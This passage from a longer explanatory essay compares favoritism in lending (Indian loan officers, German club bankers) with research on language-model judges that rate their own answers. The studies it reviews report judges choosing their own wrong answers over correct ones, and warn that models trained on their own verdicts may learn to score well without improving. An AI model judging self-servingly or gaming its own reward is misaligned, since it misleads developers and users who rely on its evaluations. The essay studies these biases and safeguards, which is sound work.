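Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, studied an Indian bank that frequently moved its loan officers around the country. They recorded the religion and caste of officers and borrowers. When a new officer arrived, some of the branch's borrowers gained an officer from their own group and others lost one. These changes resulted from the bank's rotation policy, so borrowers could not get a sympathetic officer by being good customers.

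Borrowers got more credit, needed less collateral and repaid better when the loan officer came from their own group. Favoritism alone should have led to worse loans, so Fisman, Paravisini and Vig conclude that a shared background makes it easier for lenders to get information about borrowers.

Loan sizes support this conclusion. They varied more among borrowers who shared the officer's background, as expected if the officer could tell which of them deserved larger loans. An officer who simply favored the group would have had no reason to make such distinctions.

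The tie might instead have affected borrowers' behavior after they got the loan. A borrower might repay to avoid embarrassment in front of an officer from the same community, or the officer might hide a friend's default by issuing a new loan. But repayment remained better after the bank replaced the officer with someone from another group, when neither the social pressure nor the concealment could easily continue. It is harder to rule out that the extra credit helped borrowers repay by strengthening their businesses, much as a grant can lead to more papers regardless of the proposal's merit.

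Better average repayment doesn't rule out favoritism, because better information can raise repayment enough to hide it. VoxDev's *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?*, the researchers' article for a general audience, describes the net effect of the two. They had expected to find discrimination based on personal distaste and were surprised that the benefits of a shared background outweighed its effect on default.

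The same article mentions that a bank might be tempted to send officers to areas where their own caste or religion is common, but says this would take the policy consequences to an extreme. Doing so could make lending more efficient, but borrowers from groups with few loan officers would gain little.

### German bankers who lent to members of their club

In *Rent Seeking in Elite Networks*, Haselmann, Schoenherr and Vig (2018) found the opposite in Germany. They studied an elite service club, where prominent local people meet and support charities. They combined membership records from about 400 of its branches with data on loan contracts, and compared loans between members with other loans.

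Firms got more loans from a bank if their managers belonged to the same club as the bank's managers, and these loans were significantly less profitable for the bank, according to *Good relationships help to get loans*, a summary by SAFE, the research center where Haselmann worked. The firms generally paid the money out to their owners instead of investing it. In a working-paper version of the study, Haselmann and colleagues estimated that the misdirected credit cost 0.13% of Germany's GDP annually.

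If club meetings had only helped bankers recognize good firms, loans to members should have been at least as profitable as other loans. Bankers may have learned something useful at the club, but not enough to make up for the easier terms they gave members.

In a comment on a blog post about the study, also titled *Rent Seeking in Elite Networks* (2018), the economist Paul Frijters objected that German banks often have long relationships with the firms they lend to, so a cheap loan today may be an investment in future business. If so, a few years of low returns would not show that the bank had made a mistake.

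But banks that care most about future profits should then make the most loans of this kind. Haselmann and colleagues found that state-owned banks lent more within the club than private banks did and earned significantly lower returns on those loans. The researchers suggested in an interview with Büsser, in *Elite Networks Negatively Affect Credit Allocation in Germany*, that who controls the banks might explain this. Private banks answer to shareholders, who gain from higher profits, while state-owned banks tend to answer to local politicians and have broader goals than profit set by law. Those goals might justify cheap loans to local firms, but they don't explain why members of the banker's club get more of them.

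### Why the two banks differ

The two lending studies use slightly different measures, repayment and profit. A repaid loan can still be a favor if the interest rate was too low, and only profit captures this. If a club member pays 3% interest and an equally risky stranger pays 5%, the bank earns 2 euros less a year on every 100 euros it lends the member, even if the member never misses a payment.

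Lower collateral, which the Indian officers accepted from their own group, can have a similar effect. Suppose a bank recovers 60 rupees of every 100 it lends to strangers who default, but only 40 from members of the officer's group because they put up less collateral. If 3% of strangers default, the bank loses 1.2 rupees per 100 lent. To keep its losses on the officer's group that low, no more than 2% of them can default, a third less than the rate for strangers.

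The different yardsticks probably don't explain the whole difference, because the ties differ too. People of the same caste or religion may never have met, and Indian officers soon moved to another branch, so borrowers had little time to return a favor. Members of a German club can meet for years and do each other many favors. In the Spanish exams, too, ties that let people exchange invitations seemed to lead to more favoritism than other ties did. Indian officers may also have had more to learn from a shared background if small borrowers had few written accounts, whereas a German bank can usually read a firm's accounts.

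Incentives may also matter. The fruit farm's managers stopped favoring friends when it began to cost them money, and in Germany the bankers whose incentives were least in line with their bank's interests did the most lending of this kind. The farm provides stronger evidence because it changed the pay of the same managers, whereas Germany's state-owned and private banks differ in many ways besides incentives. In India, frequent rotation could reduce or increase favoritism. An officer who will soon leave has less to gain from a grateful borrower but also may not be there when a bad loan fails. To find out which effect is stronger, a bank could tie part of an officer's pay to how the loans perform after the officer leaves, and see whether lending to the officer's own group rises or falls.

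## Language models that judge their own answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often assess their own work, because developers use the same models to write answers and to judge them. Loan officers and managers rarely do this, though they may know the people they assess. When a model chooses its own answer over another model's, it may be judging it by a lower standard, or the answer may be better. Researchers can study which explanation is right more directly than they can with people, because they can repeat a judgment with only one of the answers changed and, on some tasks, check which answer was right.

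### How a judge model compares two answers

The judge model usually receives a question and two answers, labeled A and B, without the names of the models that wrote them. It outputs a verdict that A is better, B is better, or the two answers are about equally good.

The order of the answers can affect the verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of freely downloadable models and found that swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. To account for order effects, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked for every verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts named different winners, the result counted as a tie. If only one named a winner, that winner stood.

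Developers use such verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. They also use them as rewards in training, which teach a model to produce more of what the judge rates highly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained on its own verdicts may learn to earn high scores from itself without getting better at the task. Even a small bias can change a benchmark ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in their own model family than from other judges. The median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used ranking, was 1.09 points.

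The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge chooses its own answer. A high rate doesn't prove bias, because a model whose answers are better 80% of the time should choose them 80% of the time. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the extra support judges gave their own model family over other families correlated at 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen models, which wrote the best answers, looked very biased, and the Yi models, which wrote the worst, looked almost impartial.

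### Answers that can be checked

Chen and colleagues used tasks whose answers a computer can check: 500 math problems from the MATH500 benchmark, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the short programming tasks of MBPP+. The 11 judges were models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

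To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, Chen and colleagues looked only at questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. On these questions they calculated

*legitimate share = votes for its own right answers / all votes for its own answers*

*harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers / all questions it got wrong*

They calculated both figures against each opponent, then averaged them. The table shows five of the judges on MATH500. Its first column covers all 500 problems, including those that both models got right or both got wrong.

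| Judge | Chose its own answer | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27% | 81% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 94% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 97% | 86% |

In the strongest models, about 95 to 97% of self-preference on MATH500 was legitimate. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen chose its own answer 86% of the time.

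These figures are compatible. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each. The model acting as judge is right on 90. It votes for itself on 88 of those 90 and on 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Then 88 of its 96 votes for itself (92%) are legitimate, but its harmful rate is 8 of 10, or 80%.

A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. A model that always chose its own answer would have a legitimate share of 90% in this example, because it is usually right. The same issue affects Chen and colleagues' finding that models that solve more problems are more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. Every comparison included the judge's own answer, so a strong model could judge accurately just by always choosing its own answer.

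The harmful rate doesn't have this flaw, but the 86% should be read with caution because it's an average that gives seven opponents equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them and about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% figures must rest on very few problems. The model's harmful rate was 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+.

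On math and general knowledge, stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates. Chen and colleagues consider this a safety problem, since a more capable judge might be more likely to dismiss a correct answer that contradicts its own. But strong models mostly fail on hard questions, and a judge is more likely to pick the wrong answer to a hard question no matter who wrote it.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

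Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this second explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (ICML, 2026). They checked whether the judge would also have voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

They begin by comparing how often a judge votes for itself with how often it deserves to win. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let *g* be its probability of voting for itself when its answer is better, and *h* the probability when its answer is worse. Then

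*excess over merit = a × g + (1 − a) × h − a*

*= (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − g)*

The first term in the second line is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer although it is worse, and the second is the share in which it votes against its own answer although it is better. Suppose the judge's answer is better 70% of the time, and the judge votes for it 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Their difference, 0.08, is the gap between how often the judge votes for its own answer (78%) and how often that answer is better (70%).

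To find out how much of *h* is due to authorship, Roytburg and colleagues took the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than the opponent's. They replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the opponent's, and asked the judge again. If *m* is the probability that it votes for this matched answer, then

*effect of authorship = h − m*

If *m* is 0.45 in the example, authorship accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.5. The judge would have made most of the same mistakes with an answer it hadn't written. Since its own answer is worse in 30% of comparisons, authorship accounts for 0.015 of its overall self-preference of 0.78.

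The researchers applied this baseline to the setups of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 16 models and nine sets of questions. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The other 89.6% were votes that a matched answer from another model would also have received. Half of the experiments no longer showed statistically significant self-preference.

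The models vary widely around the average. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the judge votes for the worse answer. AlpacaEval contains open-ended requests, so a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse for that task. GPT-5 decided for the news summaries.

| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Matched worse answer | Difference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
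| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

The first three judges still showed a clear excess. For Qwen2.5-72B, authorship accounts for over a third of its votes for its own wrong answers on math, though this estimate rests on only 20 comparisons. Its excess also remained significant on MMLU and MBPP+, so the math result is probably not due to chance. The model's starting figure of 54.1% is lower than Chen and colleagues' 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's voting probabilities instead of counting final verdicts.

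The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose essentially at random. It picked the worse answer half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's.

GPT-4's negative result may be due more to the matching than to GPT-4 itself. Matching ensures only that GPT-4's summary and its substitute were both worse than the same opponent's summary. The substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may still have been better than GPT-4's summaries. This is less of a problem on tasks with a right answer, because both answers are wrong.

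Roytburg and colleagues also measured how uncertain the judges were, which is greatest when a judge gives each answer a 50% chance. On questions a judge had answered badly, its uncertainty was similar whether the pair contained its own answer or the substitute, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. This suggests that the question's difficulty causes much of the uncertainty.

### Why a model may repeat its own error

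A human evaluator who knows a candidate often has extra evidence, such as having seen them work. A model that judges its own answer has only the knowledge it used to write it, so if that knowledge is wrong, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty might give that date in its answer and then, as a judge, mark the correct date as an error.

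This isn't favoritism, because the judge would accept the wrong date from any model. It isn't an information advantage either, because the judge doesn't see the quality of its own answer more clearly than a stranger's. In the model of friends and strangers, the evaluator's signal was quality plus random noise. Here the noise depends on quality, because the judge is most likely to be misled on the questions where its own answer is bad. Human specialists can have a milder form of the problem, for example when an adviser who taught a student a faulty method later sits on the student's promotion committee.

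The difference affects what an institution should do. If a judge applies a lower standard to its own answers, hiding or replacing those answers removes the problem. If it instead repeats its own errors when judging, it will also misjudge other models that make the same errors, and only a judge with different knowledge will help.

Roytburg and colleagues' baseline only partly separates the two causes, because the other model may have made a different mistake. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 56, the judge wrote 54 and the other model wrote 65. The judge may vote for 54 and reject 65 because it repeats its faulty calculation and gets 54 again. The test would count the difference as an effect of authorship.

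As a check, the researchers kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with checkable answers, this restriction reduced Qwen2.5-72B's excess from 12.8 to 7.9 points, as expected if repeated errors explained part of it. But Llama-3.3-70B's excess rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, so repeated errors can't be the general explanation for the remaining excess, which may come from models recognizing their own writing or favoring a familiar style.

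### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

A judge that works through a problem before giving its verdict might notice its own mistake. Chen and colleagues tested this by having five models write out their reasoning first, whereas the judges in the main experiment gave only a verdict. The harmful rate fell for all five models on all three tasks. On MATH500, it fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B.

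They then tried models that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained to reason at length. The one built on Qwen2.5-32B had a harmful rate of 35% on MATH500 and 5% on MBPP+. But these models also wrote their own answers, so they got different questions wrong, and the lower rates may partly reflect mistakes that were easier to spot.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of ordinary step-by-step reasoning with their baseline and called the results inconsistent. The table shows the effect of authorship, in percentage points:

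| Judge | MATH500, verdict only | MATH500, reasoning first | MMLU, verdict only | MMLU, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 |

On math, the effect of authorship rose for three of the five models when they reasoned first. On MMLU, four of the five became more likely to vote for their own wrong answers, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' result. But their likelihood of voting for other models' wrong answers rose by more, and the effect of authorship fell for all five. It also fell for four of the five on MBPP+. These figures are somewhat more favorable to reasoning than Roytburg and colleagues' own summary. The comparison is rough, though, because on MMLU the tests with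 reasoning included several times as many wrong answers as the tests without it.

Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas.

The two main studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Reasoning can make a judge better at spotting wrong answers, which lowers the harmful rate even if the judge is still more lenient with its own answers than with others. This helps anyone who only needs correct verdicts, but someone comparing the judge with its competitors also needs the leniency to disappear, and the evidence that reasoning removes it is weak.

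### Tasks without a single right answer

Developers mostly use judge models for tasks that a computer can't check, such as writing a helpful reply or a good summary. For these tasks, researchers need a substitute for the right answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a separate group from Chen and Wei's, used a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They measure bias as

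*share of comparisons the judge awards itself − share the panel awards it*

On AlpacaEval requests, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B. The panel awarded it 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B awarded it only 50.0%, so comparing just the two models' judgments might suggest that Qwen2.5-72B favored itself.

The panel is an imperfect standard. In a check on 100 requests, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Their overall results were closer, with the panel giving the stronger of two models 66% of the wins and the humans giving it 63%.

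This measure is the excess over merit from the worked example, with the panel deciding what counts as merit, so two kinds of error can cancel out here too. If the judge in that example recognized its better answers with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, its excess would fall from 0.08 to 0.01. The judge would look almost unbiased even though it still chose its own worse answers half the time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models are less biased, with scores of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. The smallest model's high score is probably not favoritism, since Roytburg and colleagues found that it votes as if at random. A model that deserves to win 8% of comparisons but votes at random will choose its own answer 50% of the time, an excess of 42 points. The low scores of large models are also compatible with their high harmful rates, because a large model has fewer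 bad answers to vote for, so even a strong tendency to choose them adds little to its total.

Reasoning models were not clearly better on this measure. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-32B awarded itself 4.8 points too many, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, awarded itself only 0.6 too many.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead of a panel of models. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families wrote the answers and also scored them. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

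*judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error*

Here *own* is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and *family* is 1 if a related model did. Leniency and *β* differ from judge to judge, so a judge that is generous to every answer isn't counted as biased. If *γ* is 0.25 and two answers have the same human score, the judge scores its own answer 0.25 higher than the other.

The coefficient *γ* was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored other models from their own families.

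The equation resembles Li's regression for grant reviewers, with *γ* as the level effect. But it has no slope effect, so it can't show whether judges' scores track quality more or less closely for their own answers than for others'. The estimate of *γ* also depends on how much of the quality the annotators' ratings captured. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but a standard measure of their agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged only 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers have real strengths that the annotators missed, GPT-4o will look biased if its scores reflect them.

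Awuni and colleagues tested whether Qwen judges support Qwen's answers more than other judges do. Both groups judged the same answers, so the comparison needed no quality score. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the rest. For Yi's answers, the figures were 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the rest. Both gaps are 7.6 points, so the Yi models, which had looked impartial, favored their own family as much as the Qwen models did. The advantage was between 3.4 and 8.4 points in all four families, and it did not shrink when the researchers adjusted a subset of comparisons for human verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study measures only favoritism toward other models in the same family.

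### Results for newer models

Most of the judges so far date from 2024 or earlier. Pombal and colleagues included some from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave judges a list of yes-or-no criteria for each answer instead of asking which of two answers was better. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed. They then calculated

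*ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes*

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts overall were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, which is not clearly different from 1.

Without a matched wrong answer for comparison, the ratio of 20 combines GPT-5's leniency toward itself with its tendency to miss the same bug when writing code and again when judging it. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 20 times as lenient with itself. When GPT-5's code fails, the bug is probably subtle, while weaker models make mistakes that are easier to see. Subtle bugs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

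Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026. Each model answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked about patient care, and each then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. The table shows four of them:

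| Judge | Average rank from the other seven | Average rank from itself | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 18.8% |

Opus 5 gave its own answers a 99.4% win rate, but most of the other judges also ranked them above almost every rival, so the rate largely reflects merit. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself a lower win rate, but the other judges ranked its answers much lower than Opus 5's, slightly below the middle of the field. Qwen 3.8 27B also ranked its own answers a little higher than the other judges did, even though its win rate was modest.

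The other models already ranked Opus 5 second on average, so it could hardly have moved itself up by more than one place. Its gap of one position therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than Sol.

Ansari and colleagues' measure also can't separate favoritism from better information. If Sol rates its answers higher for a real strength that seven other models miss, it will look biased even though its judgment is correct. The physicians' assessment of the answers could help settle this, but it was still incomplete. The gap was smaller, between 0.5 and 0.6 positions, when the same models judged simulated doctor-patient conversations.

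*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), another study of recent models, found no clear self-preference. Ten judge models scored selections that they and other models had made. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for itself and for others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad inflated the average self-preference. It was no longer significant when those two were excluded, or when the statistical model let self-preference vary from judge to judge. However, the judges differed widely, so some may still have favored themselves.

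One safeguard is to keep models from judging their own answers, much as the NIH keeps co-authors out of grant decisions. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that the rule should extend to models of the same family. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote among five judges from different families, which reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on IFEval, without lowering accuracy. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and, to a lesser extent, different families.

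## Whether familiarity causes a language model's self-preference

A judge model has no memory of writing its own answers, so authorship can affect its verdict only through something in its input, such as a style it recognizes, wording to which it assigns high probability, or a label that names the author. These cues would justify a preference only if they carried information about an answer's quality.

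### Recognizing its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model its own summaries, each paired with one by another model or a human, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

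To test whether recognition leads to preference, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, using summaries of 500 articles with the correct answers. Both models then identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across versions with different amounts of training, self-preference rose roughly linearly with how well the models recognized their own summaries.

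Judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models had written before the training, so better writing doesn't seem to justify the models' stronger preference for their own summaries afterward. The researchers also trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies showed the same relationship between recognizing their own summaries and preferring them.

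That last result could mean that recognition and preference go together regardless of how a model was trained. But training for self-recognition also made the models more confident in choosing between summaries. If a model leans slightly toward its own summary both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which is better, greater confidence will strengthen both leanings, even if neither causes the other.

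Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for summary quality. As indirect evidence of bias, they point out that when two models judged each other's summaries, their shares of votes for themselves added up to more than 100%, although only one summary in a pair can be better. A poor judge can also push the total above 100%. Suppose GPT-4's summary is better than Llama 2's 80% of the time, and GPT-4 votes for itself 80% of the time. If Llama 2 guesses, it votes for itself 50% of the time, and the total is 130% without favoritism. Llama 2 was not far from guessing, since it reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries changed places.

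Roytburg and colleagues later weakened the claim further when they repeated the news-summary experiment with their matched baseline. They found no sign that GPT-4 favored its own worse summaries, though the substitute summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a link between recognition and preference. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, the correlation between recognizing an answer and preferring it was 0.63.

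The causation could run the other way, however. A model that has to guess which answer it wrote may point to the one it agrees with. Mahbub and Feng's results for four additional judges also suggest that a judge can favor its own answer without identifying it:

| Judge | Identified its own answer | Chose its own wrong answer over a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 71% |
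| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 72% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46% | 39% |

Mistral-Small nearly always attributed its own answer to the other model, yet it chose its own wrong answers as often as GPT-OSS did.

Pombal and colleagues found that, on LiveCodeBench, judges passed faulty code they recognized as their own 1.88 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. The ratio was lower for their own code that they didn't recognize. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a judge that thinks a program is correct may be more likely to claim it as its own.

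### Predictable wording

A judge could also favor its own text without any notion of who wrote it. Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same probabilities measure how predictable an existing text is to the model. The usual summary is perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(− average log probability per token)*

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one half, the text's perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model because it generated words to which it assigned high probability.

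Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that familiarity explains self-preference. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

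An impartial judge could also show a large difference if its answers were usually better and people sometimes made mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of comparisons, and people and GPT-4 each independently identify the better answer 85% of the time. GPT-4 will then agree with 84% of the votes for its own answers but only 42% of the votes against them, because most of the votes against them are mistakes. This may explain much of GPT-4's score, since people preferred its answer in 88% of the real comparisons.

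The evidence about perplexity is stronger. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much more predictable one was to the judge than the other, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the more predictable one. Four of the six models they could test this way, and several newer Llama models, favored it more strongly than people did. For the first four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest apparent bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

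Predictability can be a sign of quality. False statements and garbled sentences should be less predictable to a model trained on a lot of accurate text, so a judge that prefers predictable text is using information from its training. But if the model has learned something false, the false statement will be the predictable one, and an original answer may be unpredictable because few people have thought of it.

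Much of what makes a text predictable is unrelated to its accuracy. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 began with a disclaimer that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues report that the cases of self-preference they looked at often involved style differences like this one rather than clear factual errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that response style affects self-preference.

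The human votes help separate the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of its familiarity. If the model judges favored predictable answers only because those answers were better, people should have favored them about as strongly. The comparison is imperfect because a judge that has better information than the voters might be right to favor an accurate answer that the voters undervalued.

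Perplexity also leaves part of the preference unexplained. Pombal and colleagues compared only the outputs that each judge found most predictable, whoever had written them. On LiveCodeBench, judges still passed their own faulty code 1.48 times as often as other models' faulty code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03, so familiarity could account for nearly all of the self-preference there.

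*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a related bias in M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in several languages. The model's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with differences in perplexity. At the same difference in perplexity, it was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

### Rewriting answers to hide the author

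A more direct test is to change an answer's wording while keeping its meaning. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality.

The judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Mistral-Small correctly chose the other model's answer 34% of the time, up from 27%, and the other three judges in the table improved by about 3 points each. Judges reacted much more when Mahbub and Feng changed the judge's own answer than when they made the same changes to answers by two other models. A loss of quality would have affected both cases about equally, so familiar wording seems to matter.

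Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own words. If familiar wording were the main cause of self-preference, the judge should have accepted the other answer more often. Instead, it chose its own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying which answer was originally its own.

Mahbub and Feng think that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. This supports the idea that a model can repeat its own errors when judging, and suggests that some apparent self-recognition is really agreement. The judge might also have weakened an argument it disagreed with while rewriting it, which would have had the same effect.

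Another test swapped the explanations, so that the judge's chosen option came with the other model's reasons and the other option came with the judge's reasons. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the other model's correct option, while the two weaker ones became less accurate. Style and agreement can therefore both influence a verdict, and how much each matters depends on the model.

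An experiment with code gave a similar but less certain result. Mahbub and Feng had a model restructure programs written by two Llama models without changing what the programs did. Llama-3.3-70B then correctly chose a GPT-3.5 program over its own faulty one 55% of the time, up from 23% before the restructuring. Its ability to recognize its own code barely changed, at 14% before and after. Restructuring seems to have reduced self-preference without reducing explicit recognition, though some of these comparisons involved few programs.

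### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

A developer can tell a judge which text it wrote, for example when a model reviews and improves its own draft, so the judge doesn't have to infer authorship. Panickssery and colleagues labeled news summaries with their authors, then swapped the labels. On the XSUM collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own. They did not clearly do so on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 did not on either collection.

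*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Songeun Chae and colleagues, tested labels on a task in which the models' answers could not differ in wording. Ten models received the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model repeatedly chose the 20 it judged most useful for a story. The choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

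The judges showed no clear self-preference in their unlabeled scores. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, since each judge should have found its own kind of selection familiar. But every selection used sentences from the same list, which removed most of the differences in wording that Wataoka and colleagues had studied, so judges could still prefer familiar wording.

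In the second experiment, the researchers paired 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 by other models that the judge had rated about equally. They presented every selection to the judge both as its own and as the work of "another language model." Judges rated the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own, and the true author made no detectable difference to the rating.

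All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but some mainly rewarded themselves while others mainly penalized other models. The table compares six judges' scores with the ones they gave without labels:

| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
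| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

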